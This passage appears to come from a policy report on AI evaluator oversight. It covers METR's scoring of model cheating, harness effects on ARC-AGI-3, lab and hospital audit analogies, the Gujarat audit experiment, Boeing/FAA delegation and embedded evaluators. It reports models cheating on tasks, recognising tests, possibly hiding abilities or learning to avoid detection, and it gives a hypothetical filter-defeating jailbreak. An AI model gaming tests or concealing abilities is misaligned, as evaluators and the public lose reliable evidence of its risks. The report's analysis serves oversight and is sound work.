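Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the task as set. Counting it as success measures whether the model reaches its goal by any means, which is closer to what a victim of a cyberattack should worry about, though stealing an answer doesn't prove that the model could do the task. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most.

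METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Two evaluators with identical data could report 11 and 270 hours, and an agency that compared them by these headline numbers might wrongly conclude that one was incompetent. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the differences may arise before scoring begins.

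### Two set-ups on ARC-AGI-3

The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI agent learns unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, provides an unusually clear example, although it does not measure danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

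With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI-designed features that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even when ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

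OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now reports both scores.

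OpenAI's argument is stronger for a test of dangerous abilities. An attacker will use the product with its memory switched on, so an evaluator that used only a generic harness could easily report a false pass. But testers cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they would find it harder to notice cheating.

OpenAI had a good reason to explain the low scores, since developers want to do well on tests of intelligence. But a developer may prefer a low score on a test of bioweapons skill, and it could get a wrong result without lying, by leaving the evaluator to work with a poor harness.

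### Models that recognise a test

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is, either because it behaves better than it would with real users or because it hides an ability. An evaluator that uses a realistic network may therefore find more risks than an equally skilled one whose exercise is obviously artificial.

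An evaluator can measure part of the effect of test recognition on a model's score by preparing two versions of a task. One has the usual signs of a test, such as a computer named "target-1", and the other looks like an ordinary company's network. The evaluator assigns runs to the two versions at random and compares the success rates. If the model does better on the realistic version, recognising the test may be lowering its score on the other. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both as tests. The agency could give evaluators a harder check by training some of its own test models to hide a skill whenever the prompt looks like an evaluation.

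None of the four methods can fully solve this problem, since a model that fools one outside evaluator may fool them all. METR took some comfort from finding that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught worse tendencies. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot determine whether it has, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. An evaluator could therefore have a perfect record on the agency's test models and still be wrong about a model that has learned to avoid detection.

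### What to standardise

The METR and ARC-AGI-3 examples suggest that the agency should specify anything that changes the question an evaluation is meant to answer, and let the evaluator choose anything that affects how well it answers that question.

| Matter | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, filters, access to the developer's own features | Agency | Otherwise evaluators test different products |
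| What counts as success, and how to treat cheating | Agency | One set of data gave METR three answers |
| Minimum budget, and the budgets at which to report scores | Agency | A larger budget can raise a score without greater skill |
| Details to report, including failures and margins of error | Agency | The agency cannot compare results without them |
| Prompts, tools and harness | Evaluator | Finding better ones is the skill under test |
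| Additional tests | Evaluator | The agency will not think of everything |

If the agency fixed the harness as well, evaluators would get similar scores, and the comparison would show only that they could follow instructions. Each evaluator could still run a short exercise with the agency's harness first, as a check on its setup. Scores in this exercise should differ only by chance, so a larger difference would point to faulty equipment or the wrong version of the model. Each evaluator would then use its own methods, and the agency would credit it with any confirmed improvement.

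An agency should compare evaluators only on findings that somebody can confirm. Buck distinguishes between generating facts, such as whether a model completed an attack, and analysing evidence to judge the overall risk. He thinks the two may need very different skills and questions whether one organisation should do both. An agency can test how well an evaluator generates facts by using models whose results it already knows, but it has no known answer against which to check an opinion about a whole company.

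NIST could help with the common format for reports. In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited organisations that conduct AI evaluations and people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists, to comment on a draft publication, AI 200-2.

### Proficiency testing in clinical laboratories

HHS has compared private testers for decades. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require laboratories to prove their accuracy regularly if they run any but the simplest tests on patients' samples. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an HHS agency, administers the rules.

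For most tests the rules cover, an approved organisation sends the laboratory five samples three times a year. The laboratory does not know the right answers. It normally has to get at least four of the five right, though blood typing requires a perfect score. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can order retraining or stop it from offering that test.

A single round of five samples is weak evidence of a laboratory's accuracy. A laboratory that is right only 60 percent of the time would be expected to pass about a third of its rounds. Over three rounds, it has about a 74 percent chance of failing at least two, compared with about 2 percent for a laboratory that is right 90 percent of the time. Repeated small tests of AI evaluators would likewise identify poor performers long before they could rank good ones.

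CLIA's test for people who read Pap smears also penalizes missed dangers more than false alarms. A pathologist reading ten slides needs 90 out of 100 points to pass, and each correct answer earns ten. If she calls a normal slide cancerous, she earns nothing for it, so she can do that once and still pass. If she calls a cancerous slide normal, she earns nothing and also loses five points, which leaves her with 85 even if she gets every other slide right. An agency could likewise penalize AI evaluators more for a false pass than for a false alarm.

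The rules also deal with cheating. Laboratories must handle the samples as they would a patient's, may not discuss results with one another before the deadline, and may not send the samples elsewhere for analysis. A laboratory that deliberately sends them away can lose its certificate for at least a year.

Test models would be much harder to supply than blood samples. An organisation can prepare thousands of similar vials, but the agency might have only a dozen suitable models, and an evaluator can recognise a model it has seen before. The laboratory scheme also often treats the answer that reference laboratories or participants agree on as correct. That is reasonable for measuring blood sugar, where the methods are well established, but if AI evaluators all made the same mistake, it would be marked as correct.

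Government inspectors also revisit some laboratories that private accreditors have inspected. MLO's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025) explains that CMS must report the results to Congress every year. These reports take a long time to appear. CMS announced its *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023) in May 2023 and the report for 2022 in September 2025. A report on AI evaluators that appeared nearly three years late would be useless for choosing between them.

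### Rechecking accredited hospitals

Hospital inspection provides a closer parallel to back-checks. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can have a state agency inspect it or hire a private accreditor that CMS has approved. There are nine such accreditors, and they oversee more than 9,000 healthcare providers and suppliers (CMS, 2026).

CMS had state inspectors revisit a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's own inspection. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes the "disparity rate" as the share of these revisits in which state inspectors found at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed and that had probably been present during its inspection. A deficiency is serious if it substantially limits a facility's capacity to give adequate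 care or harms patients' health and safety.

In the 2019 fiscal year, the average share of inspections that missed at least one serious deficiency was 42 percent for hospitals, 45 percent for psychiatric hospitals and 8 percent for home health agencies. An accreditor can score badly on this measure even if it finds most serious deficiencies. For example, an accreditor that finds 90 percent of them has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of missing at least one in a hospital that has five. Accreditors that inspect large, troubled hospitals therefore tend to score worse, even if they are as thorough as others.

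Dividing the number of hospitals where an accreditor missed serious deficiencies by the number revisited can make the accreditor look better than it is, because the total includes hospitals with no serious deficiencies. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) reports that state inspectors revisited 500 hospitals accredited by what is now the Joint Commission and found serious deficiencies in 157. The accreditor had not identified them in 123 of those hospitals, which is 25 percent of all the hospitals revisited but 78 percent of those with serious deficiencies. It had missed about 69 percent of the individual deficiencies.

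The 78 percent figure is the closest to a false-pass rate, because it excludes hospitals with no serious problems to find. GAO recommended that CMS change how it measured disparity. An AI agency should avoid the same confusion by publishing both the number of models above the threshold and how many of those its evaluators missed.

The measure also depends on the state inspectors being right. They might have judged the same facts more strictly, or a problem might have appeared after the accreditor left. A high rate could also reflect more on an accreditor's building inspectors than on its nurses and doctors, since Plunkett, in *2020 Report to Congress*, reports that CMS's concerns centred on the physical environment of hospitals.

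CMS suspended the revisits during the pandemic. Its new rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027, replaces them with visits in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor and watch it work. The inspectors will then calculate a "process disparity rate", the share of required conditions that the accreditor failed to examine. An accreditor that examined 75 of 100 required conditions would have a rate of 25 percent. In a pilot with 11 hospitals, the average rate was 10 percent, though CMS warns against drawing broad conclusions from such a small sample.

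The two rates measure different things, so the fall from 42 to 10 percent does not show an improvement. The old rate measured whether the accreditor found the problems that were there, and the new one measures whether it looked for them. Watching the accreditor at work is quicker and fairer to it, since both teams see the hospital on the same day. But an accreditor can examine every condition and still overlook a problem, and people tend to work more carefully when they are being watched.

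An AI agency that only watched its evaluators would have the same difficulty. It could confirm that they had run every test in the plan, but not that a better prompt would also have failed to elicit a dangerous capability. It would also need back-checks. These would have to be unannounced, because CMS (2026) found that some accreditors had warned facilities about inspections or let them choose periods when none would take place.

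Under the new rule, an accreditor that performs badly must write a plan to correct its work, and CMS will publish the plan. The agency also needs the power to act on a bad result. For years CMS had less authority over the Joint Commission than over other accreditors, because Congress had given the commission its status directly. Congress later removed that protection, as GAO had suggested.

### Leaks and teaching to the test

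Evaluators will learn to pass the agency's test as well as to do their job. They might keep copies of old test questions, compare notes with competitors or hire someone who helped build the test models. Even an honest evaluator might assign its best staff to an evaluation it suspects is a test.

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, partly addresses leaks of test data, though it compares models rather than evaluators. Organisations supply private data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that the data cannot end up in a model's training (NIST, 2026). All models are tested on the same data and scored in the same way, and the public leaderboard will include margins of error.

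NIST's AITE began with three tests and results from one model. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These are far from tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST wants AITE eventually to handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

An agency could reverse the closed-environment arrangement by keeping its test models on its own computers and having each evaluator submit prompts and tools to run there. The evaluator could not copy the models, and the agency would have a complete record of everything the evaluator tried. This works best for automated cyber tests. Expert red-teamers need to question a model directly, so they would have to visit the agency or connect through a monitored link.

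The best way to keep evaluators from making extra effort on an exam is to disguise it as ordinary work. A developer could agree to submit one of the agency's models as if it were the developer's own new product. This is difficult with a well-known model, which an evaluator could recognise from its style or mistakes, but easier with one the agency has trained for the purpose. The agency could also put a different harmless detail, such as an invented employee's name, in each evaluator's copy of a test. If that detail later appeared elsewhere, the agency would know whose copy had leaked.

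Any test the agency uses repeatedly will become less reliable as evaluators tailor their methods to it. The agency should retire some of the test's models each year and watch for evaluators whose scores rise on old cases but not on new ones, which is the clearest sign of such tailoring.

### Whether to publish the scores

Published scores would let people judge a verdict without seeing the evidence. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as a criticism, for an assessment in which an auditor turns a developer's private information into a public conclusion. Readers cannot check such a conclusion, but they would have more reason to believe it if they knew that the evaluator had found, for example, 55 of the last 59 hidden skills in blind tests.

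If developers choose who tests them, publishing evaluators' false-pass rates could also help a careless developer find the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, the agency would have to suspend poor performers or take the choice away from developers.

People also repeat scores without the conditions under which they were measured. The Next Web describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses, a mistake it had also made in its own coverage. If evaluator A scored 18 out of 20 and evaluator B scored 14, headlines would probably call A "the best" and B "the worst" without mentioning how they were tested.

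Each year, the agency could publish whether each evaluator met the required standard, how many cases it received, and its two error rates with their margins of error. It should keep secret the test models and any breakdown that would show a developer which abilities a particular evaluator tends to miss. Congressional committees and the agency's inspector general could see the withheld material, since an agency might otherwise hide bad results to protect its reputation.

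The agency should calculate the scores from reports that evaluators send it directly. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions and understood the review to concern only confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on such information. If the agency relied on published reports, developers could influence an evaluator's record by choosing which findings it could publish.

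## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

A competent evaluator may still pass a model that should fail, because it could lose the developer's next contract by reporting a failure. In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

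### When leniency pays

Let G be the business an evaluator gains by giving a false pass, L the value of its licence, and d the chance that the agency catches the false pass and withdraws the licence. Honesty pays only if

d × L > G

If leniency brings in $2 million and the licence is worth $10 million, d must exceed 20 percent.

Getting d above 20 percent is hard because the agency has to pick that evaluation for a back-check, the second team has to notice the error, and officials have to act on it. If the agency repeats one evaluation in five and the second team spots half of the false passes, d is at most 10 percent. At that detection rate, the agency would have to repeat more than two evaluations in five to get d above 20 percent. A shortage of licensed evaluators would lower d further, because officials would hesitate to revoke a licence.

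The agency can also influence the other two terms, G and L. G includes the fee and anything else a developer can offer, such as consulting work, early access to its models or a job. L depends on how much the evaluator could earn from honest work in future, so an evaluator with thin margins has little to lose. Paying evaluators well therefore helps only if the agency also checks their work, because otherwise they can keep the extra money without changing what they do.

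The inequality assumes that evaluators deliberately weigh their gains against their losses. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work which suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Threats would do less to prevent this bias, because the auditor believes its own report. A nonprofit may value its reputation far more than its income, which makes L larger than its financial accounts suggest.

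### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to hire certified private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and wastewater pollution. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories reported paying only about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

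The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system, and the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
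- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary auditors' readings were. Ordinary auditors reported particulates from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at 7 percent of plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

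| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent but, as the table shows, did not end them. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

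The plants also cut their pollution in response. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports this as a 28 percent fall in air and water pollution, but the original article found a clear fall only for water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

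Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This was probably because the regulator seldom shut down plants that were slightly over a limit, but used its severest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because all the reformed plants received the whole package. Auditors' readings at those plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which hints that this part was important. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover an honest audit. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300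 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor at random, and the factory pays a fixed fee. The polluter can evidently keep paying for the audit, provided it has no say in who does it or what it costs.

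### What carries over to AI

The same firms reported differently once the client could not choose them, which is the most useful result for AI. An agency could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators without knowing anything about elicitation.

Random assignment would work less well with so few companies. If a field had three licensed evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one again, and it would soon know all three well. Conflict-of-interest rules could leave only two eligible. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex settings where this is the case, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. An AI agency might assign an evaluator for two or three years and then require a change. The evaluator and the developer would become familiar with each other, but the developer could not end the assignment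 early or extend it.

The larger difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is how easily the results can be checked. In Gujarat, colleges checked the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology. Checks on AI evaluations would seldom be as cheap or as conclusive.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be hard to copy. With a dozen cases a year, a bonus for the most accurate evaluator would mostly reward luck. The agency could instead pay an evaluator a bonus for each dangerous ability it finds that another evaluator missed, once the agency confirms the finding. This bonus would reward effort without ranking evaluators, and an evaluator could not earn it with a false alarm.

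Gujarat's auditors had mostly either skipped inspections or reported something other than what they found. Better incentives can fix both problems, but they cannot make up for an honest evaluator's tools being too weak to reveal what a model can do, though a guaranteed fee does remove the temptation to save money by stopping early.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, but about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment still filed no audit in a given year. CISA and HHS have no comparable power over developers, and an accurate report that a model is dangerous will change little if nobody can act on it.

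### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated checks to outsiders for decades because it cannot employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers to act for it. Under a programme it created in 2005, a manufacturer selects and manages a unit of its own employees, who act for the FAA in checking that a design meets the rules.

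Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know this. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had avoided presenting MCAS as a new function, a description that could have brought closer scrutiny. It also found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed to this.

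Roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Hadfield and Clark note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that this oversight was inadequate. More staff would have solved only part of the problem, because an agency that delegates the detailed work gradually ends up reviewing summaries instead of examining the systems themselves. Its engineers get less practice, those who want to do engineering leave for the manufacturer, and eventually few people remain who could spot a misleading summary. The FAA lost some of its expertise even though it began with a great deal, and CISA would begin with very little expertise in testing models. CISA should therefore run a few complete evaluations itself every year, even if a private evaluator could do them more cheaply.

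Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a large aircraft manufacturer picks for its unit and assign advisers to them. The law bars managers from interfering with the unit's work and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical design feature. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire specialists.

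The unit's members are still Boeing employees. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In terms of the inequality above, the law raised the chance of catching a bad finding but left Boeing much of its leverage over them.

A licensed AI evaluator would be more independent than Boeing's unit, because it would not be on the developer's payroll. But it would become more like Boeing's unit if its staff worked in the developer's offices for years and hoped to get jobs there.

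### Four ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that evaluators need a "viable business model". There are four main candidates for that model.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | Quick to arrange, no public money | The evaluator fears losing the client |
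| Levy on developers, paid into a common pool | The evaluator's income does not depend on its verdict | Needs a statute |
| Agency contract | Can cover classified tests and back-checks | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Philanthropy | Can support work that no developer wants | Unreliable, and gives no right of access |

Having the developer pay the evaluator is acceptable if an agency assigns the evaluator and fixes the fee, as in Gujarat. But no developer will volunteer to pay for back-checks, in which a second team looks for errors in a favourable report, so these need another source of funding.

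A levy on developers can fund both the evaluators and the agency's back-checks. Suppose cybersecurity and biological risk each had two evaluators that cost $5 million a year apiece, and the agency spent another $4 million a year on back-checks. If six developers split the $24 million total equally, each would pay $4 million a year. Dividing it in proportion to revenue would be fairer to smaller companies. The telephone fund that the Supreme Court upheld in *Consumers' Research* is a precedent for making an industry pay into a pool under an agency's control. However, a levy doesn't stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators if they still choose who receives the money.

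When a federal agency hires the evaluator, the developer has no influence over payment, but the evaluator may hesitate to embarrass officials, for example by reporting a danger in a model that the White House wants released. Multi-year contracts would help, since an official could not quietly let one lapse after an unwelcome report.

Philanthropic donors have funded much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. Donors also cannot force a developer to give evaluators access, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can still stop working with that evaluator.

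A levy with assigned evaluators looks best for routine tests, and agency contracts look best for classified work. Philanthropy would be more useful for developing new methods, where nobody needs a verdict by a deadline.

### Separating the money or enforcing the licence

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for advanced AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a proposal by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, was published by the Council on Foreign Relations the same month. They accept that such a body could work but object to leaving its funding undefined. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial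 crisis. FINRA's safeguard is a board with more public members than industry members, but its critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three functions, both organisationally and financially. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not contribute money to them. Developers would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations, such as RAND, for its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for civil rights. Developers would also sign agreements tying several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models they use only internally,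 so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

The last idea is the strongest because it protects an evaluator when a developer stops cooperating, which is the easiest way for a developer to punish it. The separation has two gaps. First, Nguyen and colleagues are less definite about who pays for the evaluations than about who pays for the specifications, although the evaluator's income creates the sharpest conflict of interest. Second, infrastructure is less neutral than it looks, because the choice of harness can change a model's score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A developer-funded toolkit that drew out too little of a model's ability would make it easier for every developer to pass.

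Hadfield and Clark, who wrote before this proposal, would let developers choose and pay. They recognise that a private regulator may help its clients cheat, but they rely on the threat of losing the licence to deter it. They also expect supervision to become easier, because the government would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, add that only a government can grant and withdraw such licences with public authority. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers.)

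Nguyen and colleagues try to shrink G, the reward for leniency, while Hadfield and Clark try to raise d × L, the expected penalty. Enforcement could well be enough in a field with a thousand clients and frequent, measurable failures. Advanced AI has neither, and there might be as many evaluators as developers, in which case the regulator would save no work by supervising evaluators instead of developers. Duflo and colleagues observe that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. Because false passes are so hard to catch, an AI agency should put most of its effort into reducing G. If assignment and a common pool cut the gain from leniency from $2 million to $200,000, a 2 percent chance of losing a $10 million licence would balance it.

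### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have meanwhile begun making their own arrangements with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's and can therefore watch training and question staff as well as test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did take place during internal work that a test before release would not have covered.

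Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

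On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the developer and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, hardly depends on Anthropic, but it could still lose a growing line of business by writing a harsh report, so G is large.

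METR's position looks better, particularly if it accepts no fee. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. But access can also be a reward, and Anthropic can still withdraw it.

CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, which makes it harder to discover that a system passed an evaluation it should have failed.

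On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

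Neither company's arrangement includes a licence that an agency could revoke, or an agency that back-checks the work. A lenient evaluator therefore risks mostly damage to its reputation, and only if someone else discovers the mistake. Using several evaluators helps more if they examine the same claims than if each has its own subject. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

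Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the government should back embedded evaluators. He thinks these evaluators are more likely to go easy on their hosts when developers can refuse evaluation, and that a government mandate would let them be more adversarial. In his plan, government backing could start with a White House request and continue through agency contracts or an industry body that the government guides. An informal request would be fast, but it would make evaluators depend on the favour of whoever was in office. Leicht would prefer legislation but doubts that Congress will act in time.

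### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord of 29 September calls for each company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that the accord left open who would fund these auditors or evaluators, what access they would get and whom they would report to. A developer could apparently comply by hiring a firm that also sells it other services.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the agreements described above. The signatories promised in December to hire an auditor by the end of the year, which suggests that some of the other four (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) had not yet done so. A company that misses the deadline faces no legal penalty. Hadfield and Freedman warn that such self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules because it looks like accountability.

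The signatories could remove much of the conflict of interest without waiting for Congress. Each could pay three years of evaluators' fees into a fund it does not control, sign an access agreement for the same three years, and let the fund's trustees choose the evaluator. A company could still refuse to join, but if it joined, it could no longer replace its evaluator after a bad report.

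## One supervising agency or several

OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber and "High" for biology, so under sector delegation both CISA and HHS would have had to review it. Two agencies know more about the hazards than one, but they double the paperwork and may reach different conclusions. The main bills in Congress avoid these problems by assigning the entire review to a single department or agency.

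### A 30-day review with two agencies

Suppose testing is compulsory, and a developer submits a new model on a Monday, 30 days before it wants to start selling. CISA supervises the cyber evaluator and HHS supervises the biological one. The 30 days contain 22 working days, and the draft licences would give each evaluator access to the model for 20 of them. That would leave two days for repairs, retests and a decision, so this schedule cuts testing to 11 working days.

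| Days | What happens | How time is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The developer delivers the model and gives both evaluators access | Two contracts, two security checks |
| 4–15 | The evaluators test separately | Neither hears what the other has found |
| 16 | The agencies and the developer receive the reports | Officials in each agency read only their own |
| 16–22 | The developer disputes errors of fact | The agencies wait for the final versions |
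| 17–24 | The developer repairs the safeguards | The agencies ask for different repairs |
| 25–29 | The evaluators retest | The agencies disagree about which earlier results still hold |
| 30 | The agencies decide | Nobody has the power to settle a disagreement |

The delay at the start is the easiest to avoid. If each agency arranged its own access, the developer would have to build two test environments and might supply slightly different versions of the model. A joint intake office could instead hold one saved copy and give both evaluators access to it.

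On day 16, the cyber evaluator reports that the model, with its filters off, completed an attack on a simulated company network in 12 of 30 attempts, which puts it above the threshold. The evaluator has also found a jailbreak that defeats the filters on almost every hacking request. The biological evaluator reports that the model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous, but that two specialists failed to get past its filters. This evaluator considers the safeguards adequate.

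A jailbreak that works on almost every hacking request may well work on biological requests too. HHS could then approve the model because of filters that CISA's evaluator has already broken, and the two findings would seem compatible because they concern different hazards. Each evaluator should therefore have to share any jailbreak with the other on the day it finds it.

The developer then trains a stronger filter. Since the model itself has not changed, the agencies can keep the capability results and repeat only the safeguard tests. If the developer had retrained the model, both evaluators would have to start again, which would delay the release.

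On day 30 the agencies agree on the test results but disagree about timing, because each gives priority to the danger it knows best. CISA wants hospitals and utilities to get the model immediately so they can find their own software flaws before attackers do. HHS wants two more weeks because its specialists have had only three working days with the new filter.

### Breaking the tie

If a release needs the consent of both agencies, either can stop it. If each agency wrongly stops 5 percent of safe models, and their mistakes are independent, together they would stop about 10 percent (1 − 0.95²). Five agencies with the same error rate would stop 23 percent. But if both agencies had to object to stop a release, HHS could not stop a model alone, even if it was certain that the model could help someone start a pandemic. Letting either agency stop a release is safer, as long as each objection expires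 unless the agency renews it with reasons.

Someone must still settle disputes about timing and conditions. Congress could give one named official the power to decide who gets a model first and with which filters, but not the power to overrule an agency's finding that the model is above a threshold. In this example, the official could let a few dozen hospitals and utilities use the model under contract, with the biological filters on, while HHS finished its tests.

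No candidate for that job is neutral. The National Cyber Director might favour CISA, and the Commerce Secretary has a duty to promote the industry. Requiring the official to publish the reasons for each decision would help more than a long search for the right person.

### The FRONTIER Act

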